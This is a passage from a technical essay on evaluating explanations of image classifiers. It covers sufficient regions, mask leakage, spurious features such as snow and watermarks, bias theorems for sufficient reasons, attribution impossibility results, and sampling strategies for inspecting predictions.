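The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Using the ten patches that L2X selected, its own predictor was 75.0% accurate and the evaluator was 54.0% accurate. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods, and L2X came last on average.

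The digit result shows only that leakage is possible, because L2X learns its code during training and backward selection has no such training. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* tests a case closer to backward selection. It takes masks from ordinary feature attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and trains a ResNet-18 on the black-and-white masks alone, without the image's pixel values. The best of these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

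The paper explains the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the image after the fill. Then
$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x') .$$
The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the filled image. With a constant fill, which Carter and colleagues used, the hidden pixels are easy to spot, so the last term is close to zero and $I(x';C)$ includes nearly all of the leak.

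A simple case is a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the mask always covers the object, a retrained network can predict the side from the position of the mask.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still runs a separate test that fills the removed area in a way that is harder to spot, because the shape of that area can leak information in standard tests.

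An engineer repeating the 2021 retraining test can add two controls. The first is to train a network on the masks alone and measure how much accuracy remains. The second is to run the chosen pixels through a network trained on random pixels, which could not have learned a code based on the positions of the chosen pixels. The second control would have taken Carter and colleagues almost no extra work, since they had already trained such networks.

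### What masked images say about whole ones

Leakage undermines the retraining test but not the first result. The original networks weren't trained on masked images, so they couldn't have learned any code from the masks, yet they predicted classes with 99% confidence from a few dozen pixels.

Those images are nothing like the training photographs, however, and a network can react to the fill as well as to the visible pixels. Carter and colleagues stress that their regions contain only unmodified pixels, unlike adversarial examples (images subtly altered to fool a classifier), but blanking out 95% of an image is also a large change. There are more than $10^{80}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a long search may find combinations that happen to trigger one particular network. That would explain why other networks have poor accuracy on the same pixels, but so would Carter and colleagues'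 view that every network learns its own pattern.

The case for overinterpretation convinces me that these small regions are sufficient for a correct prediction when the rest of the image is filled with a constant value. I find it much less convincing as an explanation of why the networks classify whole photographs correctly. The pizza example at least leads to a prediction that someone can test with ordinary photographs, such as one of an empty plate on a table, while a scatter of 25 pixels doesn't.

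### Whether a small region is a warning

If small regions tend to be meaningless, their size might be used to flag suspect predictions without human judgement. Carter and colleagues found some support for this. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller regions than correctly classified ones at every threshold, for all three networks. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made the regions larger, so confidence doesn't explain the difference.

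Two changes that enlarged the regions also improved some measure of accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. The regions presumably grew because each had to work for several networks at once. Blanking out a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images by one point but raised it on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. Because masked images are a kind of damaged image, training on them may have taught the network to cope with corruption, whether or not the larger regions also helped.

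Kelly and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ImageNet. They applied ReX to 15 models from five families, using 1,000 photographs, and compared correct and incorrect predictions on the 500 photographs with available labels. The table shows one model from each family.

| Model | Region size, correct | Region size, misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 89.0% |
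| EVA Giant | 5.2% | 6.5% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.8% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | 23.1% | 27.1% | 80.0% |

Misclassified images had larger regions for all 15 models, by an estimated 2.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between the models.

The two studies set different conditions. Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence and excluded every image that didn't reach it. ReX only requires the predicted class to remain the most probable, so Kelly and colleagues could include predictions in which a second class was nearly as probable. Hiding a few pixels can put that second class ahead, so these predictions need larger regions. Many errors have a close second class like this. The datasets and search methods also differ, so the different conditions may be only part of the explanation.

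Comparing models by region size is even riskier. The models with the smallest regions were among the most accurate, which fits poorly with the idea that small regions are a bad sign. Kelly and colleagues call these models "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting. They also suggest that a small region shows that a model handles masked images well, which would be a strength. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that handles masked images well will keep its prediction with fewer pixels, whatever it has learned about the object.

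A region's size also depends on the search method. For Inception v3, ReX's regions covered 23.9% of the image on average to keep the top class unchanged. Carter and colleagues needed only 9.1% to keep the confidence at 90%, which is a stricter requirement. They used different photographs, and only ones with confident predictions, but much of the difference is probably because ReX doesn't remove unnecessary pixels at the end of its search.

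Kelly and colleagues propose comparing the size of a new region with the sizes from earlier correct and incorrect predictions. They acknowledge that this may have limited practical value, and an average difference of 2.6 points is too small to be much help in judging a single photograph. Size is more useful for deciding which predictions to inspect first. A region of 2% would be ordinary for "bearskin" but very unusual for "English foxhound", so the comparison should use only regions from the same model, class, search method and fill.

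The models' regions also differed in location. On a photograph of a seashell, ResNet152's region was in a completely different place from the other models' regions. On a photograph labelled "home theater", a ConvNeXt and an EVA model had very similar regions, but ConvNeXt predicted "television" and EVA predicted "home theater", so a region in the right place doesn't show that the model has interpreted it correctly.

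### How often the influential part lies outside the object

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is on most of the ImageNet validation set. They used a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 squares. They removed the token of one square at a time, which avoids having to fill in the missing square, and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. Then they divided the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential square lies outside the box.

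Kang and colleagues tested three versions of the same architecture. One learned from labels in the usual way, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from unlabelled pictures. They left out 11,221 photographs in which the box around the object covered almost the whole image.

| | Usual training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct (26,317 images) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
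| At least one model wrong (12,458 images) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On the images that all three models classified correctly, DINO's most influential square was usually inside the box. Its average ratio was 0.35, and because the ratio is almost never negative, at most 35% of the images can have a ratio of 1 or more. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 64% and 68% for the other two models. The true shares may be far lower, since a few very high ratios can raise an average a lot.

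Training clearly matters, because DINO's ratio was about half that of the other two. Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified images involve more spurious features, but their breakdown supports this mainly for small objects. When the box covered 121 to 160 squares, the ratio for the usual training was lower on misclassified images (0.39 vs. 0.51). They always measured the effect on the correct class, so for misclassified images their results show which squares support the right answer, not which ones led to the wrong one.

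The highest ratios came from a few classes. Among correctly classified images, "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" averaged between 2.6 and 5.0 for all three models. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found several causes. Sports photographs often show players, whose uniforms and helmets indicate the class. Some boxes are drawn inconsistently, around a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and around the entire field in another. Photographs labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can look nearly identical, but the rest of the keyboard counts as outside the object only when the label is "space bar". In some photographs the influential squares lay on a watermark, a fault that engineers would especially want to find.

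Small objects also score high simply because they cover few squares. If a ball covers 2 of the 196 squares and the influence of each square were random, the most influential one would lie outside the box 99% of the time. Large objects can score high for a different reason. When one square of a dog is missing, the neighbouring squares still show the dog, so each square has little influence on its own. In the correctly classified images, removing the most influential square lowered the probability by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average. A ratio between two such small numbers can be high even when the object as a whole matters far more than anything around it.

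Kang and colleagues compared their measure with a second one, which adds noise to either the object or everything else, on 4,375 images from 20 classes. The two methods agreed on whether the object or its surroundings mattered more in 63% to 77% of the images, depending on the model. This is above the 50% expected by chance if both outcomes were equally common, but too low to judge a single image by one method. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the measure on images with known spurious features.

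### Measurements on newer kinds of model

Many recent systems match images to text instead of choosing from classes fixed during training. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested two of them, CLIP and SigLIP2, on videos that place a person doing one activity against the background of another. The models had to choose among 400 activities from a single frame. CLIP named the person's activity in 4.3% of the videos and the background's in 15.1%, and SigLIP2 had similar results. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89.1% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast". The test favours the background because the person's activity is hard to recognise without movement. The results still show that these models often answer from the background when it conflicts with what the person is doing.

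Diffusion classifiers, which use an image generator to classify pictures, have a more basic weakness. They try to reconstruct the image from a description of each class and pick the description with the smallest total error. A large background contributes many pixels to that total, whatever the object is. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), removing the background left a conventional classifier's accuracy about the same, at 97.1%, while the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell to 81.3%. Part of this drop may come from the blank background, which is unusual for an image generator.

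*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a different failure in vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. It presents six questions that three open models, including Qwen3-VL, all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence. Removing the relevant part of the picture barely changed that confidence. In some cases the models answered that a clearly visible object was absent. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Looking for the region behind such an answer could mislead, because the answer may come mostly from the wording of the question.

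An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture, though. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) examined 149 yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered or removed the pictures. Every alteration lowered the model's support for "yes", and without any picture, average support fell close to the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Yet the answer often stayed the same. An engineer who hides parts of a picture should therefore record the answer's probability as well as the answer.

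## What a region does and does not show about the model's reliance

At a threshold of 0.9, the wolf photograph has two minimal sufficient regions: the snow alone, and the head together with the body.

The snow alone keeps the prediction, so the classifier labels at least one picture without a wolf as "wolf": the snow surrounded by the fill. This doesn't show that the classifier needs snow to recognise this wolf. Hiding only the snow lowers the probability by 0.04 and leaves it above the threshold, so the classifier hardly relies on the snow for this photograph.

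Delta debugging returned only the head and body with one grouping of the patches. A result like this would hide the snow's effect, so the engineer would see the intended content and approve the classifier.

LIME gives a different impression because, in the wide-kernel limit, it assigns the snow a weight of 0.46, the head 0.29 and the body 0.18. This ranking is accurate for half-hidden copies of the photograph but not for the complete photograph, as in the earlier watermark example.

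No single patch is a necessary region in this example. The probability falls below 0.9 only if the software hides part of every sufficient region, which means hiding the snow and either the head or the body. An engineer who hid one patch at a time would wrongly conclude that no patch mattered.

### A feature in one reason or in all of them

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, worked out what such a mixture of reasons implies. They treat a classifier as a function of yes-or-no features, some of them protected, meaning that decisions should not depend on them. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an individual's characteristics that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. They prove two results:

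- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

One of their examples is a classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected.

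| Applicant | Good grades | Passed exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Admitted | Grades and exam; grades and hometown |
| Bob | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Admitted | Grades and sex; grades and hometown |
| Heather | Yes | No | No | Yes | Admitted | Grades and hometown |
| Nancy | Yes | No | No | No | Rejected | Exam, sex and hometown |

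Lisa's admission is unbiased, because her grades and exam would get her in whatever her sex or hometown. But her other minimal sufficient reason is good grades and a rich hometown, and this proves that the classifier is biased. Good grades alone can't be enough, or the reason wouldn't be minimal, so the classifier must reject some applicant with good grades. That applicant can't come from a rich hometown, because the two together always lead to admission. Changing only that applicant's hometown would therefore change the decision. Nancy and Heather differ only in hometown, and the classifier admits one and rejects the other.

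The wolf photograph is like Lisa's application. If an answer counts as "wolf" only at 0.9 or above, the classifier answers "wolf" on a masked version of the photograph when the snow is visible or when both the head and body are. With snow as the protected feature, the decision on the complete photograph is unbiased, but the classifier is biased. The proof also shows where to look for the bias. When the head is visible but the body is not, the classifier answers "wolf" only if the snow is visible too. A wolf half hidden behind a rock is therefore a better test of reliance on snow than one in full view.

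*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* doesn't require the sufficient reasons to share a protected feature. Bob, for example, stays admitted if only his sex or only his hometown changes, but is rejected if both change. Similarly, if snow or a watermark alone were enough for "wolf" but the animal alone were not, hiding only the snow or only the watermark would leave the prediction unchanged, while hiding both could change it. An engineer who suspects several features should hide them together as well as one by one.

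One sufficient reason without a protected feature is enough to prove that a decision is unbiased, but a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, and a search that finds only some of them may miss it. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes an applicant, Robin, whose admission has five sufficient reasons, three of which include a protected feature. Someone who saw only those three would wrongly call the decision biased. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing the reasons by computing a single formula that covers all of them, but they must first convert the classifier into a suitable logical circuit.

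A simpler test for a suspected feature is to hide it with a given fill and run the classifier once. If the prediction stays the same, the rest of the image is sufficient and must contain a minimal sufficient region without the feature. If the prediction changes, a smaller region without the feature could still be sufficient, because hiding more of an image sometimes restores the original prediction.

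### Every possible value or a single fill

A sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense guarantees the classifier's decision whatever values the other features take, but searches on images test only one or a few ways of filling in the hidden pixels. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, draw the same distinction between logic-based methods and their own tool, which paints hidden pixels in one masking colour.

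The difference is large for photographs. For the snow to be sufficient in the logical sense, the classifier would have to answer "wolf" even if the rest of the picture showed a school bus. Hardly any small region of a photograph could pass that test. The two theorems apply exactly to the 16 ways of showing or hiding each of the four patches with one fill, but they don't automatically extend to other pictures.

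Evidence that the classifier uses snow is stronger than evidence that it doesn't. If two masked pictures differ only in the snow and get different answers, the classifier responds to the snow, at least in pictures like these. If the answer stays "wolf" when the engineer covers the snow with grey, the classifier may still use the snow, because grass or a sandy beach in the same place might change the answer.

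A region containing snow is evidence against the classifier only if the snow affects the classifier's output. A region from ReX, for example, may contain snow that makes no difference. Hiding the snow inside the region and running the classifier again shows whether it matters.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, offer a compromise between one fill and every possible value. They define an explanation relative to a set of situations that the user chooses. The region must produce the class in all of these situations (sufficiency), and part of the region must belong to a cause of the class wherever the region and the class are both present (necessity). Because both conditions are strict, they also define a partial explanation, in which each condition only has to hold with a stated probability. For example, if the snow produces "wolf" against 70 of 100 equally likely backgrounds,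 its sufficiency is 0.7. This number is more informative than the word "sufficient", as long as the report describes the backgrounds.

### How many sufficient regions a photograph has

Real photographs often have several sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the minimal sufficient regions they found include part of the racket, and ResNet50 still labels each one "racket" with a probability of about 0.23. A third shows only part of the player's shorts and gets the same label with a probability of 0.25. A tool that returned only one region could easily have missed the shorts.

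The number of regions depends on how much they may overlap and how much of the original probability they have to keep.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each ImageNet validation photograph into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of VGGNet's original probability. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) used the same grid and threshold on 5,000 photographs and 13 networks. Chockler and colleagues searched 3,923 photographs for regions that didn't overlap.

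| | Network | Requirement | Overlap allowed | Average regions per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues | VGGNet | 90% of original probability | None | 1.9 |
| Shitole and colleagues | VGGNet | 90% of original probability | One square | 4.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 13 networks | 90% of original probability | Any | 6.8 to 12.6 |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | 90% of original probability | None | 1.7 |
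| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | Same top class | None | 3.4 |

(The averages for Chockler and colleagues follow from their counts of photographs with one region, two regions and so on.)

Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.9 non-overlapping regions per photograph and say that two is the most common number. But their breakdown shows a single region for 79% of the photographs, which implies an average closer to 1.2, so their figures need caution.

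In the counts from Chockler and colleagues, the share of photographs with only one region depended heavily on the requirement. Of the 3,923 photographs, 333 (8%) had only one region when the class just had to stay on top, compared with 2,052 (52%) at the 90% requirement. The number of regions found in each photograph is a lower limit, because a search can miss some. Overlapping regions also matter, since snow combined with an ear and snow combined with a paw could be two different ways to reach "wolf".

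In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) looked for separate regions that are each enough for the classifier to keep its top class. Like SIS, their software hides each region it finds and searches the remainder. It found six regions in a photograph that ResNet-101 labels "Egyptian cat". One contained the right eye and facial stripes, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. Other pictures of cats had three or more regions. When they ran LIME and four other feature attribution methods on the first photograph, some highlighted the eyes, some the nose and some the ears. They suggest that the methods disagree partly because the network has several ways to recognise the cat.

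Predictions with more regions were more often correct. On the ImageNet validation set, ResNet-101's accuracy was 53.8% for photographs with one region, 80.8% with two and 93.7% with ten or more. A photograph with a single region is therefore worth checking. But a high count doesn't show that the classifier relies on the right features, because the count doesn't depend on what the regions contain. If snow appears with wolves in both the training and validation photographs, it adds a region and also raises accuracy.

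Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets of squares is enough for a confident answer, and compositional if its answer depends on many squares and its confidence falls gradually as they are removed. They removed squares one at a time from the sufficient regions and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability. ResNet50 had about 300 per photograph, and Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300. For a network like Swin-T, a sufficient region is one of many similar combinations, and which of them count as sufficient depends largely on the threshold.

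Seeing several regions helps people predict what a classifier will do. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students which of two partly hidden versions of a photograph would get the higher probability. Students who saw a graph of three sufficient regions answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for students who saw one of two kinds of heatmap. Guessing would give 5. The graph also showed how removing squares from each region lowered the probability, which is close to what the students had to predict. Another group saw the regions without this information and scored significantly lower than those with the full graph. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that the heatmaps helped no more than having no explanation, perhaps because they drew people's attention to a single region.

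### A region on the object

A region shows where in an image a classifier responds, but not which property it responds to there, such as colour, texture, shape or sharpness. Kawano and colleagues found that the regions for "ladybug" contained black dots on red. The same regions could mean that ResNet-101 recognises the insect's wing cases, or that it would also label a red dress with black dots "ladybug".

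The same uncertainty applies to the wolf's head. The classifier may use the shape of the muzzle, the grey of the fur, or the slight blur of a photograph taken from far away. The blur is a spurious feature even though it lies on the animal, and so is a photographer's signature printed across the fur. Measuring how much of a region lies inside the animal's outline would count both as intended content.

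VGGNet mislabels a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart". Shitole and colleagues report that a fence on the coast gives "shopping cart" a probability of 52% by itself and over 83% together with its reflection in the water. They explain that the fence looks like a shopping cart. The region shows only where the evidence is, so this explanation, though plausible, comes from a viewer looking at the fence.

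Some image properties, such as a sepia tone, have no specific location. Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and noted that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain it. Suppose that any visible patch of sepia is enough for "retro" and that hidden patches are filled with grey. With 60 patches, almost all LIME copies show some sepia, so the model labels almost all of them "retro" and every patch gets a weight of about zero. A search for a minimal sufficient region returns a single patch, and which one depends on how the search breaks ties. If that patch happens to show a vintage car, the explanation looks sensible even though the model relied on the sepia tone.

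The number of sufficient regions would reveal the problem here, because each of the 60 patches would be sufficient by itself, including plain sky. If almost any patch is enough, the classifier may be relying on a property of the whole picture, such as its tint, its sharpness or traces of file compression. The same pattern appears if the fill itself produces the class, which is another reason to test a completely hidden picture first. If the fill is the mean colour of each patch, the hidden picture would still be sepia.

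Changing one property while keeping the location fixed can separate some of these explanations. Comparing grey and mean-colour fills does this for the texture of the snow. Testing colour, blur and marks on the object requires separate altered images.

### A region off the object

A region in the background is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background. In the wolf photograph, the snow is sufficient although the prediction hardly depends on it. The shorts in the tennis photograph are a similar case, since other sufficient regions included the racket. One could test whether ResNet50 also predicts "racket" for someone in similar shorts who isn't holding one. It may well not, because 0.25 is a low probability and a complete photograph contains evidence for many other classes.

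The shape of the hidden area can also mislead, as with the greyed-out bird. If a patch of snow ends exactly at the wolf's outline, showing only that patch leaves a grey silhouette of a wolf, which may cause the classifier to output "wolf". Enlarging the hidden area into a plain rectangle removes the outline. If the classifier still outputs "wolf" from the remaining snow, the silhouette wasn't the reason.

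Some classes have no object to highlight. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that answers "no tumor", a case they describe as difficult for other methods. The evidence for that answer is that the whole scan looks healthy, so a small region would be an odd explanation. A search may still return one, because hiding most of a scan can push a classifier towards "healthy", as with the brain scans earlier.

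A region off the object may also show context that the designers meant the classifier to use, such as the habitat of a fungus.

### From single photographs to a rule

A single pair of photographs that differ only in the snow can prove that a classifier sometimes responds to snow, but not how often. "The classifier relies on snow" is usually meant as a general rule, so it needs evidence from many photographs.

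Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, measured how badly such a generalisation can fail, using a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" got an attribution of 0.48, the highest in the sentence. This suggests a rule that words at least as positive as "memorable" get attributions of 0.48 or more. The rule applied to 1.6% of the words in the reviews and was correct for only 3.1% of those. To make it correct about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which shows little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive review.

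They propose three measures for any such rule.

- **Coverage** is the share of all features to which the rule applies.
- **Validity** is how often the rule is correct when it applies.
- **Sharpness** is the probability that the attribution of a randomly chosen feature would fall outside the range the rule predicts.

Sharpness is needed because a vague rule is easily correct. The narrow rule had a sharpness of 99.8%, and the wide one 28.6%.

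All three measures also apply to images. Take the rule "a patch of snow has a weight of at least 0.3 for 'wolf'", and suppose an engineer runs LIME on 200 photographs with 50 patches each. If 500 of the 10,000 patches show snow, the coverage is 5%. If 350 of those 500 have a weight of at least 0.3, the validity is 70%. If only 8% of all patches reach 0.3, the sharpness is 92%, and snow patches reach that weight far more often than patches in general. If 65% of all patches reached 0.3, a validity of 70% would barely distinguish snow from the rest of the image.

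The engineer should choose the rule on one set of photographs and test it on another, as Zhou and colleagues did. Otherwise the rule may fit only the photographs used to choose it. The 150 exceptions are also worth looking at because they may share a feature, such as snow in shadow.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) starts from explanations instead of a rule. It describes how to select a small set of local models, such as LIME's linear fits, that together approximate the classifier on as many inputs as possible. It defines coverage as the share of inputs for which at least one selected model matches the classifier within a chosen error. For images, this requires features that mean the same thing in every photograph, because patch 12 may show snow in one and an ear in another.

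A rule describes attributions, so even one with high validity describes the classifier's reliance on a feature only if those attributions track how the classifier's output changes when the feature changes.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used attributions can fail to do this. Their results cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_j$ of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a set of reference inputs $X$, called the baseline:
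$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] .$$
It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline, often a black image, to the input.

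The question in the theorem is how the output behaves when one feature changes slightly around its present value. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a slightly brighter watermark would change the prediction. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition.

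Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies
$$\text{specificity} \leq 1-\text{sensitivity} .$$
Sensitivity is the worst-case probability, over the possible models, that the test flags a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the worst-case probability that it passes a model that doesn't. If a test is guaranteed to flag 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, it can be guaranteed to pass at most 10% of those that don't, which is no better than guessing.

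A model whose only feature is the watermark's brightness shows why. If the brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(0.8)-f(0)$. One model outputs 0.5 at every brightness. Another outputs 0.5 up to a brightness of 0.8, after which its output climbs steeply to 0.9. The watermark's attribution is 0 in both models, but only the second model's output changes when the watermark gets slightly brighter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the present value, some model in the set has both.

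This result is stronger than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests, because the models in the proof are simple. The paper describes the result as unsurprising on the grounds that a linear summary can't capture a very complicated model. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a separate impossibility result, in which one group of correlated features is enough to make scores for single features fail, and a positive result for scores given to groups.

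These methods may still be informative despite the theorem. It covers the worst case, which may not occur in the networks that training produces. It also concerns small changes, and hiding a patch is a large one. In the example with one feature, the attribution equals the effect of replacing the watermark with the baseline.

When the classifier uses several features, the attribution may also fail to show whether hiding one of them would change the answer. With a fully hidden picture as the baseline, SHAP gives the snow 0.5, as LIME did, both when either the snow or the head is enough and when both are needed. Hiding the snow changes the answer only in the second case.

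The theorem does not cover LIME or searches for sufficient regions. But Bilodeau and colleagues included LIME in their experiments, which tested whether attributions could identify the features that affect a network's output. On images, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, LIME and gradients sometimes did much better.

The image result is weak evidence against LIME as engineers use it for this check. Bilodeau and colleagues scored single pixels instead of superpixels, and changed them with random noise instead of hiding them. They also used 100 samples per explanation, fewer than the 784 pixels in their smallest images.

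Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what to find out about the model, then running it repeatedly to test that directly. To test whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, the engineer changes the feature to $n$ random values in that range and flags the model if the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. This never flags a model that ignores the feature. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, the probability of flagging a model that does respond is at least
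$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$
If $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ is 0.1, 22 runs give a probability of at least 90%. For a watermark of ten pixels and $L=1$, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%. At 1,000 images per second, this takes 20 seconds. A network whose output can change more abruptly needs more runs, because random values are more likely to miss a narrow jump.

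## Choosing images and testing a suspected feature

An engineer has to suspect a feature before testing it directly, and the suspicion usually comes from explanations of individual images. A held-out set may contain tens of thousands of images, too many to study a region for each one, so what the engineer can find depends on which images they pick.

### Which images to inspect

Errors are worth examining first because a spurious feature causes an error when it appears with the wrong class, like the husky in snow. But if every wolf in the held-out set stands in snow and no husky does, a classifier that relies on snow makes no errors there. In that case, its most confident correct answers are more useful to examine, since they probably include the images with the most visible snow.

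Each data source also needs its own sample, because hospitals, cameras and websites leave their own marks on images. A sample of the whole collection can easily miss a small source.

Once an engineer suspects that a classifier relies on a particular feature, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the classifier's output on images that contain the feature, for the class the feature would favour. The images must contain it because an explanation can't highlight a hospital tag in an X-ray that has none. The class matters because the usual LIME picture shows only the patches that support the class being explained. If a classifier treats snow as evidence for "wolf" but still correctly labels a husky in snow, the picture for "husky" may leave out the snow, while the picture for "wolf" would highlight it.

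Samples chosen in this way suggest what to test but don't show how common the problem is. Even if LIME highlights snow in 20 of 25 errors, it could highlight snow in only a tiny share of all predictions. Estimating that share requires a random sample of predictions.

### How many images a random sample needs

If a feature appears in a share $p$ of all images, a random sample of $n$ images contains it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of including the feature, the engineer needs
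$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$
rounded up. For a rare feature, this is roughly $3/p$.

| Share of images with the feature | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.36% | 825 |

The last row comes from a real collection. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined 408 chest X-rays from one repository with 112,120 from another. Someone inspecting X-rays at random would need to look at 825 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the smaller repository. Sampling each repository separately avoids this problem.

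Sampling by class helps in the same way. Suppose horses make up 5% of a photo collection and a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. Tagged horse photographs then make up 1% of the collection, so a random sample of the collection needs 299 photographs, but a sample of only horse photographs needs 14.

These numbers are minimums, because an image that contains the feature may not reveal the problem. If a feature appears in 1% of images and the explanation highlights it only half the time, a 95% chance of seeing it highlighted at least once requires 598 images instead of 299. A single highlighted tag may also look like an accident. The same chance of seeing a 1% feature at least three times requires about 630 images. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that an AI system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that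 problems only become clear across many.

At the speed Lindl and colleagues reported, LIME takes 22 minutes for 299 images, while a person who spends half a minute on each takes two and a half hours.

### Submodular pick

Choosing images by their explanations can save some of that time. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick for a person who has time to look at only $B$ explanations. The method starts with a table that has a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight that LIME gives feature $j$ on input $i$. The importance of a feature is
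$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}} ,$$
and the coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of all features that have a nonzero weight on at least one of them. The software picks the input with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage the most until it has $B$ inputs. The chosen set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose someone had already sorted the patches of four wolf photographs into named features.

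| Photograph | Animal | Snow | Fence | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Importance | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Photographs A and B tie for the highest coverage, 1.98. If the software picks A first, B adds nothing, C adds 0.55 for the fence and D adds 0.63 for the watermark, so it picks D next. An engineer with time for two photographs then sees both the snow and the watermark, rather than two photographs of animals in snow.

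With the newsgroup posts, the method helped people choose the better of two classifiers more often than randomly picked posts did. Ribeiro and colleagues left an image version to future work because patches, unlike words, don't mean the same thing from one input to the next. They suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour histograms, which would probably treat snow, clouds and a white wall as the same feature. A segmentation model that names regions could separate them, but it would miss features without a name, such as a blur.

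The definition of coverage also needs to change for images. In the text experiments, LIME gave weights to only a few words per post. With the library's default settings for images, LIME gives almost every patch a nonzero weight, so a photograph in which snow has a weight of 0.003 would count as covering "snow". Counting only weights above a minimum, such as 0.1, fixes this.

### Grouping explanations by where they point

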